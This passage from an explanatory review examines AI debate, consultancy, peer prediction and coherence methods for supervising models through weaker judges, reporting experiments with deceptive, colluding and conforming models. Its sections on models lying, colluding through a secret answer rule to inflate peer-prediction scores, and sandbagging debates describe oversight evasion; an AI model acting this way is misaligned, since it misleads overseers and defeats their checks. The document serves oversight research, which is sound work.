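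In the experiment, 507 people across five conditions each judged a single debate or consultancy. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after a debate, with no beliefs added to the models' instructions.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
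| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the evidence that debate is better is weaker than one might expect from the total of 507. The reported percentages fit a debate group of 92 people and a consultancy group of 80, and with groups of that size, the gap of about nine points after the exchange could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started well below 50%. When people are partly guessing between two options, an unusually low score tends to rise on a second attempt, so some of the improvement may not have come from the debate.

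Other results from the study support the same conclusion but are not decisive. A separate group read a debate before discussing it in a panel, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, though this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. On a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, a third group scored 58.4%, which isn't clearly above chance. More confident people were again more accurate. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

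Every model in the table started out far more accurate than the people did, so the table doesn't establish that people are better judges than models. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably learned the facts in training. A model that already gets 85% to 93% right has little to gain from a debate and can still be talked out of a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy after consultancy as after debate, so its decline wasn't specific to debate. Only Gemma, the smallest model in the table, had plenty of room to improve, and it ended up at chance.

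To give the larger models more room to improve, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. The instructions told the judges to keep to their assigned perspective but also to revise it if given strong reasons. The judges that barely changed may have given more weight to the first instruction.

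These results only partly fit the idea that debate works best when the capability gap between debater and judge is moderate. Carro and colleagues note that the idea fits the results for the small models, which may have been too weak for the debate, and for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too close to the debater in capability. But the gap was presumably largest for people, and they improved. People and models also differ in much more than capability, and the researchers call their interpretation tentative.

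### Judges who have already made up their minds

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. To study its effects, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, either as two debaters or as one consultant with a randomly assigned answer. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

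| Accuracy in percent | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All judges | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream and skeptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. The paper emphasizes debate's 15-point advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges, but that advantage was larger than for skeptics because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. For skeptics, the difference between the protocols was not significant.

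Compared with consultancy, debate helped judges keep right answers but did not clearly help them correct wrong ones. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it at similar rates under both protocols. Among those who were at least 70% confident in their wrong answer, 33% corrected it after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

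The judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate, with an average Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). But a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so even after debate, the judges' stated confidence was only slightly better than that baseline.

The random assignment of the consultant's answer matters a great deal here. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer and 37% of the time when it defended the false one, as calculated from the session counts and accuracies that Rahman and colleagues report. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, one that chose correctly about 70% of the time would give them the same accuracy as debate, and a better one would give them higher accuracy. So the experiment doesn't show that debate beats asking a good model for its opinion.

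Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing that comparison. Their 192 participants, who knew that the model was mostly right, answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. All of them could question the model freely, but half first read two arguments by a model, one for each answer, as in double consultancy.

People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw neither, but the arguments had no clear overall benefit. The two groups combined scored below the 75% they would have reached by always trusting the model. The arguments made people less likely to move towards the model's answer, and an exploratory analysis found that this made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. But people who saw the arguments also had worse Brier scores than those who didn't, the opposite of what Rahman and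 colleagues found for debate.

In a second study, participants checked a model's answers by searching the web and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People who expect a model to be right may therefore find support for its mistakes even when they have outside sources. Most debate experiments avoid this problem by not telling the judge which answer the model prefers, but in real use the judge will often know.

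Models instructed to play biased people are not reliable substitutes for them. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, the judges scored 77% to 79% after debates. The human participants and GPT-4o without a persona both scored about 70%. Carro and colleagues used similar methods to instill beliefs in models, whose accuracy was then close to that of humans. Carro and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of how strongly the instructions override the model's existing knowledge.

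### What predicts a benefit

Debate is more likely to help a weak judge when one of the models knows or notices something that the judge doesn't and can present it in a form the judge can check, such as a matching quotation or a failing test case. When the judge already knows as much as the models, or can't check what they say, an extra argument gives it little useful information and may mislead it. The size of the capability gap between the models and the judge is a poor guide to whether debate will help.

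How impressive each result is also depends on what debate had to beat.

| Experiment | Against the judge alone | Against a consultant with a random answer | Against a consultant that chooses its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories (2024) | 28 points better, for people and models | 10 points better for people, 22 for models | Not tested |
| Text questions with nothing hidden (2024) | Better for one of four judges, worse for two | Better | No better overall, but fewer wrong answers accepted |
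| Programming and grid puzzles (2026) | Better on three of five pairs | Not tested | 7 to 16 macro-F1 points better on three of five pairs |
| COVID-19 claims, people judging (2025) | 7 points better than their first answers | 10 points better | Not tested |
| Scientific topics, people judging (2026) | 16 points better than their first answers | 9 points better, possibly by chance | Not tested |

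In the third row, the judge saw only the proposed solution, with no arguments for or against it. This baseline is needed to tell whether debate helped the judge or consultancy hurt it. When Elasky and colleagues later added math problems, the gpt-oss pair scored 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy, but the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution. Debate did better than consultancy because the consultant's advocacy lowered the judge's score, while debate left it roughly unchanged.

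Only the programming and puzzle experiments show a clear gain in the last column, which is the hardest test. Those gains come from three pairs of models, two of which were tested on the same 120 puzzles, and the critic was free to agree. No experiment in the table shows that two debaters with fixed, opposing sides make a judge more accurate overall than a consultant that picks its own answer.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and a judge on a sample of the intended task before relying on debate. The test is easy to run. The critic and the judge each classify the same solutions, and the supervisor looks at whether the critic does better and whether the judge checks what the critic says. However, the sample must have known answers. For questions that nobody can yet answer, a supervisor would have to assume that the critic's advantage on easier questions carries over to harder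 ones.

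## How can agreement between models mislead the judge?

Agreement between two strong models may reassure a judge who can't check their answer, even when the answer is wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on disagreement resolution, each pair of consultants ended up agreeing on at least 96% of the contested questions. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, although many of those answers were wrong.

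### How often agreement was a trap

The judge's results give a rough count of the agreement traps. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a wrong verdict on 229 of the 619 questions with complete results. Only 12 questions ended in open disputes, so at most 12 of these errors came from disputes, and at most two came from rejecting a true agreement. That leaves at least 215 traps. If the judge instead got all 12 disputes right and corrected two false agreements, there were 231.

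| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | 367 | 252 |
| Ended in agreement | 365 | 242 |
| Judge accepted the agreed answer | 363 | 242 |
| Agreement traps | 145 to 151 | 70 to 80 |
| Share of agreements that were true | 59% to 60% | 67% to 71% |
| Stronger consultant's first answers that were right | 65% | 65% |

Between 35% and 37% of the contested questions ended in a trap. For GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three benchmarks, 50 to 56 of 88 questions did. Across all three benchmarks, the answers this pair agreed on were right less often than Claude's first answers.

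The judge could reject an agreement, but it did so only twice with the first pair, so it caught at most two of about 150 traps. It caught none with the second pair. Accepting the agreements wasn't necessarily unreasonable, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, answered only 11% to 25% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the benchmark. Replacing an agreed answer with its own would usually have made things worse. But it had no good way to tell true agreements from false ones, since both could come with coherent explanations.

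These rates apply only to contested questions. In ordinary use, a judge would also see questions that both models answer correctly from the start, which would make agreement look more reliable, and questions on which both start with the same wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues filtered out the latter, so their data don't measure shared errors that exist before the discussion begins.

### Which model gives way

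Jiang and colleagues also report how often each consultant kept or changed its answer, using the four moves described earlier. The first four columns give the percentage of each model's moves that were of each type. The last two, calculated from the first four, show how often each model gave up an answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Consultant | Persistence (stays right) | Recovery (wrong to right) | Overthinking (right to wrong) | Stubbornness (stays wrong) | Gave up right answers | Gave up wrong answers |
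|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 50.3 | 36.1 | 7.8 | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.1 | 43.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 44.2 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 27% | 48% |

A consultant that followed the evidence would abandon wrong answers much more often than right ones. GPT-4o abandoned both at almost the same rate, and Claude's rates differed by only four percentage points. Kimi's differed by 21 points, which helps explain why the answers it agreed on with GLM were more often correct.

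In both pairs, the weaker consultant conceded more often. Suppose GPT-4o and Claude decide independently at each turn, at the rates in the table. If Claude holds the right answer, the turn has a 48% chance of ending in a true agreement and a 6% chance of ending in a trap. If GPT-4o holds it, the chances are 7% and 44%. The agreed answer therefore depended much more on which model conceded less than on which was right. This works well enough when the model that concedes less is usually right, but the judge is mostly getting one model's opinion, endorsed by the other.

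### Agreement that comes too soon

Suppose models A and B both tell the tribunal judge that the last day to serve the notice is 6 March, when it is 5 March. A may have dropped its objection because its task was to reach agreement, or because B, or a majority of models like B, seemed sure. Both models may have misunderstood "clear days" from the start. Or B may know the right date and be arguing for the wrong one on purpose. The judge could read much the same text in all four cases, but the cases call for different safeguards.

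The clearest evidence of premature agreement comes from Chen and colleagues, who had models discuss an error-detection task and seek consensus. When the models' first verdicts differed, whether a verdict was right had little effect on whether they settled on it. Strong models gave up correct verdicts when they talked to weaker ones. This may be why GPT-4o-mini had a lower F2 score after discussions with the weaker Mistral Small than on its own.

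Disagreement resolution doesn't instruct the models to agree, yet they agreed on 98% of the questions, so an instruction to agree isn't the whole explanation. The stopping rule may contribute, because it ends the exchange once the answers match, and a model that switches answers as often as GPT-4o can match its partner temporarily. Requiring the answers to match for two turns in a row would show how many of these agreements were stable.

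### Giving way to the majority

*Conformity*, the tendency to adopt a group's majority view, is easier to measure with more than two models. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven model judges. As in their tests of single judges, they gave each judge a true or a false general belief, splitting the panels two to one or four to three. The judges read a debate and answered individually, then deliberated for three rounds, stating their main points, replying to one another and giving final verdicts. Uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels mixed five models and also gave the judges different demographic personas.

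In uniform three-judge panels, 25% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

Minority judges should give way when they are wrong and hold firm when they are right. In uniform panels, they did the reverse.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
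|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Diverse panels reversed the pattern. The difference between uniform and diverse panels was statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21).

In the uniform three-judge panels, right minority judges reported slightly more confidence than the wrong ones, 81.5 against 78.7 out of 100, so low confidence doesn't explain why the right ones gave way. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong position may have been more persuasive. Alternatively, the judges may have held on more tightly to a false belief than to a true one, even though the researchers induced both in the same way. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show whether the diverse panels did better because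 of their different models or their different personas.

Requiring consensus lowered the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which the majority had been instructed to hold the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. A lone judge with the wrong belief could sometimes persuade two colleagues who had the right one, so conformity wasn't the only problem.

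Counting the judges' separate votes after the debate gave 53.8% accuracy, or 55.3% with votes weighted by confidence. When judges deliberated without having to reach consensus, the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels barely changed, while that of diverse seven-judge panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussing a debate in small groups didn't help human judges, who were 63.0% accurate beforehand and 62.2% afterwards.

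These panels are only indirect evidence about consultants, because their members had equal standing and the researchers supplied their starting beliefs. But in both settings, models read each other's reasoning and then keep or revise their beliefs.

### Mistakes that models share

Agreement between models is stronger evidence for a judge when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, without talking to each other.

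| Overlap in their mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Share of agreements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Half of each model's mistakes | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| All of them | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing. The judge might as well have asked one model and believed it.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much real models' mistakes overlap on their error-detection tasks. They imagined a perfect judge who picks the right side whenever two models disagree. Depending on the pair and the task, this judge would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes. Both models made the remaining 23% to 82%, and they gave the same wrong verdict each time because the only options were "error" and "no error". The overlap was smaller for models from different companies. Similar training is a plausible reason for the shared mistakes,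 but the calculation measures only the overlap, not its cause.

Resolving disagreements well can't fix mistakes that the models share, because the models don't disagree about them. Collaborative debate, for instance, never sends these mistakes to the judge. Assigning the models opposing sides at least makes one of them argue for the right answer, although it may argue badly if it believes the mistake.

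Adding more similar models doesn't solve the problem. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 71% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested panels in which the judges shared a model and the majority shared a belief, and found no significant gain from increasing the number of judges from three to seven under any decision method.

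### When a model misleads on purpose

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models from that year and found that one participant arguing for a wrong answer usually lowered a group's accuracy, by 10% to almost 40%. Adding participants or rounds helped little.

As explained earlier, a dishonest model that never concedes can do more harm in disagreement resolution than in debate, although Jiang and colleagues expect the harm to be about equal. They didn't test this, but their table of moves allows a rough estimate of the difference. If A starts with the right answer and gives up right answers at Kimi's rate of 27% per turn, it has a 21% chance of keeping that answer for all five turns against such a model. At Claude's rate, the chance is 5%. If the judge guesses when the models still disagree and otherwise accepts the answer they agree on, the judge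 would be right about 10% of the time at Kimi's rate and 3% at Claude's.

In a competitive debate, A can't concede, so the same guessing judge would be right half the time. A skilled liar could lower that rate, but judges in Jiang and colleagues' worst debates still chose the right answer about a third of the time. The estimate for disagreement resolution is rough, because a model that has held out for two turns may be less likely to yield on the third. The rates also come from models that weren't trying to deceive each other. But the gap is large enough that the claim of equal harm looks doubtful.

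Forbidding debaters to concede also keeps their dispute visible to the judge. If the judge can postpone a decision or call in an expert, seeing the dispute is useful even when the judge can't tell who is right. The dispute is a more informative warning when the debaters are defending their own first answers, because assigned sides produce a dispute on every question, including those on which the models agree.

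The two protocols differ less in how vulnerable they are if both models collude. In disagreement resolution, the models can immediately agree on the wrong answer. In a debate, the model defending the correct answer can argue badly on purpose while the debate still looks genuine to the judge. Rewarding each debater for winning gives it a reason not to collude, and some scoring rules aim to discourage collusion without a debate.

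### What the judge can do about it

Collecting each model's answer before any discussion is the easiest safeguard, and the collaborative protocols in these studies already do it. The judge also needs to be given those first answers, which the published prompt for disagreement resolution leaves out. Without them, the judge may have no sign that two models with matching answers began by disagreeing. When two models reach the same answer separately, the second answer is at least partly independent evidence, but agreement from a model that has just been talked out of a different answer is much weaker evidence.

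A judge could send an expert every question on which the models' first answers differ, and accept the answers on which they agree. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the expert would have had to review 25% to 40% of the responses, which may be too many. This method would also not catch mistakes the models shared from the start.

Using dissimilar models reduces those shared mistakes, but it doesn't prevent a model from conceding wrongly. Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs, each combining models from different companies, and more than a third of their contested questions still ended in a trap. Dissimilar models are more likely to disagree when one of them is wrong, but something else then has to settle the dispute correctly. A much weaker partner can also make the stronger model less accurate. The best partner is probably a model of similar ability that makes different mistakes.

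Checking quotations made little difference when Chen and colleagues used Llama and GPT-4o-mini as collaborative debaters. When they removed the quotation check, F2 fell by 0.7 points on fact verification and rose by 0.7 points on answerability, changes small enough to be noise. When they also removed the stated confidence and the self-audit, F2 fell by about four more points on fact verification but rose by another two on answerability.

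Keeping dissent in the transcript directly addresses premature agreement, provided that some dissent survives. In disagreement resolution, only 12 of the 619 questions ended with an open dispute, while the judge was wrong on 229. A warning triggered by disagreement between the final answers would have missed at least 217 of those errors. The transcript would have to preserve the objections a model raised before it gave way and its reason for dropping them. A weak judge may still be unable to assess those objections, in which case they would mainly show an expert where to look.

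When an expert can check a few answers, the judge can also find out how far to trust a particular pair of models. If a third of their agreements are false, checking ten at random has a 98% chance of turning up at least one false one. Finding it doesn't identify the others, but the judge then knows not to accept the pair's agreement as proof.

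## Can models be rewarded for agreeing without being rewarded for colluding?

When models discuss a question, they can talk each other into a wrong answer. A supervisor could instead keep them apart, ask each the same question, and reward both when their answers match. But like the reward for consensus, this is easy to exploit, since models that answer "yes" to every question always match.

*Peer prediction* rewards agreement only when an outsider would not have expected it. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described the method in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback from people when nobody can check their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models. The models answer without seeing each other's answers or arguing before a judge. A *predictor*, which can be a much weaker model, supplies the probabilities that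 determine their scores.

### The score

Suppose A and B have each answered the question about the tribunal deadline. The predictor estimates how likely B was to give the answer it gave, first without seeing A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

score of A = log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

With natural logarithms, A's reward is about 1.03 when the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.70, and about −0.92 when it falls from 0.25 to 0.10. If B always says "yes" and the predictor has learned this, the probability is 1 with or without A's answer, so A's reward is 0.

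Good answers should score well because better-informed people can predict what less-informed people will say, but not the other way round. Qiu and colleagues illustrated this with a puzzle in a talk about the method. The puzzle asks how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. It makes 4, one more than the obvious answer of 3 (the ratio of the radii), because going around the circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that others will say 4.

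Each model reports only its answer, and a separate predictor turns that answer into a prediction of the other models' answers. This prevents a model from predicting the others honestly while answering the question at random, which it could do if it made its own predictions and was rewarded for predicting well and being hard to predict.

### How the procedure runs

Each model takes turns as the *source*, whose answer receives the score, and as the *target*, whose answer the predictor tries to predict. A model's total score comes from its turns as the source. The predictor can also earn a score based on the probabilities it gave to the targets' actual answers, which rewards it for stating its real estimates. Qiu and colleagues didn't need this second score in their experiments because they assumed their small predictors were honest.

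In the prompt, the researchers tell the predictor that Alice and Bob are students who answer questions independently. They show it three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. They measure the probability that the predictor assigns to Bob's exact text, both with this prompt and with one that leaves Alice out.

The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the models' reasoning, so the reasoning accounts for most of the score. This lets the method compare free-form answers, where a majority vote wouldn't work. But a source might also score higher by reasoning or writing like the target, even if both are wrong.

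### What the theorems guarantee

In the theory, each participant has a private answer and can either report it or replace it with another according to some rule. Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and predictors have a *shared prior*, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of private answers is. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

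Suppose the two possible deadlines are equally likely, and A and B each independently believe the right one 80% of the time. They will agree 68% of the time. A predictor who knows this and expects honesty will start with a 50% chance that B will name each date, then move to 68% for the date that A names.

| What A does, if B is honest | A's average score |
|---|---|
| Names the date it believes | 0.07 |
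| Always names 5 March | −0.07 |
| Names the date it doesn't believe | −0.21 |

The general proof uses the same idea. The average score for honest answers equals the *mutual information* between them, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. A model that replaces its answer according to a rule cannot add information about what the others believe.

The argument depends heavily on the shared prior. In the circle puzzle, an ideal predictor that is given the answer "4" still predicts that most people will say 3. A naive predictor may expect the others to say 4 as well, and then a model that has the right answer would get a higher reward by saying 3. The theory therefore requires a predictor that can account for how the participants' answers relate, even if it can't solve the problem.

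Theorem 2 allows priors to differ. It assumes that the participants' and predictors' priors come from the same population and don't differ too much. If there are enough participants (*n*) and predictors (*m*), then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The stated condition is

n, m ≥ 16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far the priors can differ. For a question with four options, setting I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1,470 participants and the same number of predictors. Free-form answers would require far more.

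The main training experiment used four participants and one predictor, which was much weaker than the participants and so hardly a typical member of the same population. The theorems explain why the method might work, but evidence that it works with a small, weak predictor has to come from experiments.

### Retraining a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine, and hid the answer key from the procedure. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and the researchers instructed one copy to deceive. The predictor, SmolLM-135M, was about 59 times smaller, with 135 million parameters.

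The researchers finetuned an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a model judge's ratings, even when the judge was a 7B model.

This shows that a very small model can pick out useful training examples without an answer key. But three of the four participants were honest, so the pool contained good answers for the deceptive model to learn from. The researchers also scored the answers before this training began, so the experiment doesn't test how the method holds up against a model that can try out new answers and learn which ones fool the predictor.

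### Telling honest models from deceptive ones

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive participants without any training. Each test used copies of one model, some instructed to be honest and some to deceive. As a baseline, a model judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, its ratings predicted honesty worse than random guesses. Peer prediction still worked in the only pairing where the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor, which matched a 27B model with the 0.135B predictor.

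The deceptive prompts were artificial, so the researchers also tested a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Small predictors worked better here too. The pattern also held when the researchers mixed participants from different model families, which they did to make sure that the score wasn't just measuring how similar the honest answers were to each other.

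Qiu and colleagues call this *inverse scaling*, because the method became more resistant to deception as the predictor became weaker relative to the participants. They suggest that a capable predictor gains little from the source because it can work out much of the target's answer alone. A weak predictor has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more.

Comparing the scores with the answer key shows both the benefit and the risk. The participants were four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct. Such correlations tend to be low because correctness has only two values.

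| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A supervisor with only a 0.5B model would do better to use it as a predictor than as a judge. A 7B model would be better used as a judge, because peer prediction with a predictor of that size gave wrong answers higher scores than correct ones on average.

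However, size alone isn't enough to choose a predictor. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when a 0.36B predictor assessed 3B participants and on 81% when a 7B predictor assessed 1.5B participants, but on only 44% when a 3B predictor assessed 7B participants. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers. As with critics in proposer-critic debate, a predictor chosen this way may not work as well on questions without known answers.

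The theory also doesn't account for these two-participant results. For an ideal predictor, A's answer is exactly as informative about B's as B's is about A's, so the two should receive equal scores (leaving aside the score for predicting oneself, which the paper's main algorithm includes but its proofs omit). The score therefore doesn't capture the asymmetry in the circle puzzle. When the honest model wins, that is because the real predictor falls short of the ideal in a helpful way, which another predictor might not do.

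How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects.

### Sincere mistakes

Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee is only that models report what they believe. Suppose A, B and C all sincerely think "clear days" has to do with weekends and answer 6 March, while D gives the correct answer, 5 March. D may receive the lowest score, because its answer doesn't help the predictor anticipate the others, whereas A, B and C's answers help it anticipate each other.

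An experiment with different numbers of deceptive participants suggests how this could happen. With a 7B predictor and four participants, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. These models were instructed to lie, but the predictor cannot distinguish a shared lie from a shared mistake. A 0.36B predictor still favored the honest models when two of the four were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were.

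Models often make the same mistakes. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that when several models failed the same question in a set of competition mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also tested five ways of combining up to 125 answers per question from five models. None reliably improved on a single answer across four sets of yes-or-no questions. The models were also better at predicting what other models would say than at judging whether an answer was right.

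One of the five methods was the *surprisingly popular* rule, a relative of peer prediction that picks the answer with more votes than the models predicted. In the circle puzzle, it would pick 4 if a few people knew the answer and hardly anyone expected others to give it. The rule needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues claim in an appendix that the rule helped on this exam, but the individual models' accuracies, between 8% and 29%, support the negative result. They didn't test the score that Qiu and colleagues use, and 35 questions is a small sample, but their results still cast doubt on the idea that a group of language models usually contains an informed minority.

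Models from different companies are less varied than they appear. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more overlap among accurate models and among those with the same developer or underlying architecture. It is easy to assemble a large pool from copies of a model, but the variety that Theorem 2 needs is much harder to obtain and may become harder as models improve.

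*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models to choose among 12 solutions that one strong model had written for each reasoning problem. On every benchmark with room for improvement, this worked better than any other method that didn't use the answer key. The paper attributes the gain to differences in the models' errors and estimates a minimum error rate that comes from shared mistakes.

### A secret that two models share

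Although the score doesn't reward an answer that everyone always gives, two models can still earn a high score by secretly agreeing on a rule for choosing their answers. Suppose A and B agree to answer 5 March when the question has an even number of letters and 6 March otherwise. Without the rule, a predictor initially gives each date a 50% probability. If it has learned from earlier questions that A and B always match, seeing A's answer will raise its probability for B's answer almost to 100%. Each model then earns about 0.69, roughly ten times the honest score in the earlier example, for answers that have nothing to do with the deadline.

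Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out because it assumes that a model can base its report only on its private answer. A weak predictor may also make such a rule easier to hide. If the predictor detected the rule, it could predict B's answer without A's help, and the reward would disappear.

Models might share such rules without planning to. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than their general preferences for certain letters would explain, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Training on peer prediction scores could strengthen habits like these if they scored higher than honest answers.

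Models could also agree to lie consistently. If they all name the date they don't believe and the predictor accounts for this, they still get 0.07, because a predictable lie is as informative as the truth. The same is true of the payoff for collaborative debate. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different score, based on mutual information, which also doesn't change when a model consistently swaps one label for another. Its Theorem 1 proves that no equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty, but others can give the same score, and training could end up at one of them.

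Amii's *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* notes that peer prediction also has equilibria in which participants don't make the effort to evaluate carefully, so their reports carry no useful information. Such reports earn nothing under the score that Qiu and colleagues use, but a participant may still prefer that to working hard for an average reward of 0.07. The paper proposes adding limited access to ground truth, which can give participants a reason to do the work.

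The score can also discourage a model from revealing what only it knows. If A is the only model that understands "clear days", and this knowledge doesn't help predict how the others will answer, A gains nothing by sharing it. This is a problem when supervising the strongest model, whose most valuable answers may be those no other model could give. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues propose large and diverse groups, possibly including people, as a remedy for both hidden knowledge and collusion. They describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution.

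### Looking for consistency within one model

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, which looks for consistency across many questions instead of many models. It starts with unlabeled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to a single pretrained model. The model estimates the probability of each claim's label given all the other claims and their labels, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

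Empty agreement is a problem here too, because labeling every claim "true" makes each label easy to predict. Peer prediction deals with this by subtracting what the predictor already expected. Wen and colleagues instead penalize contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both being labeled "true". Their search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one label at a time, and repairs contradictions as they appear.

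Models trained on the resulting labels were as accurate on math solutions and common misconceptions as models trained on the answer key. The method identified whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. The assistant matched, on average, a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

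These results suggest that a pretrained model can contain knowledge its supervisors lack, and that searching for consistent answers can elicit it. But the search finds a concept that is already prominent in the model, which may not be the one the supervisor wants. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. A rule against contradictions would also fail to correct a coherent misconception, such as always reading "clear days" as a rule about weekends.

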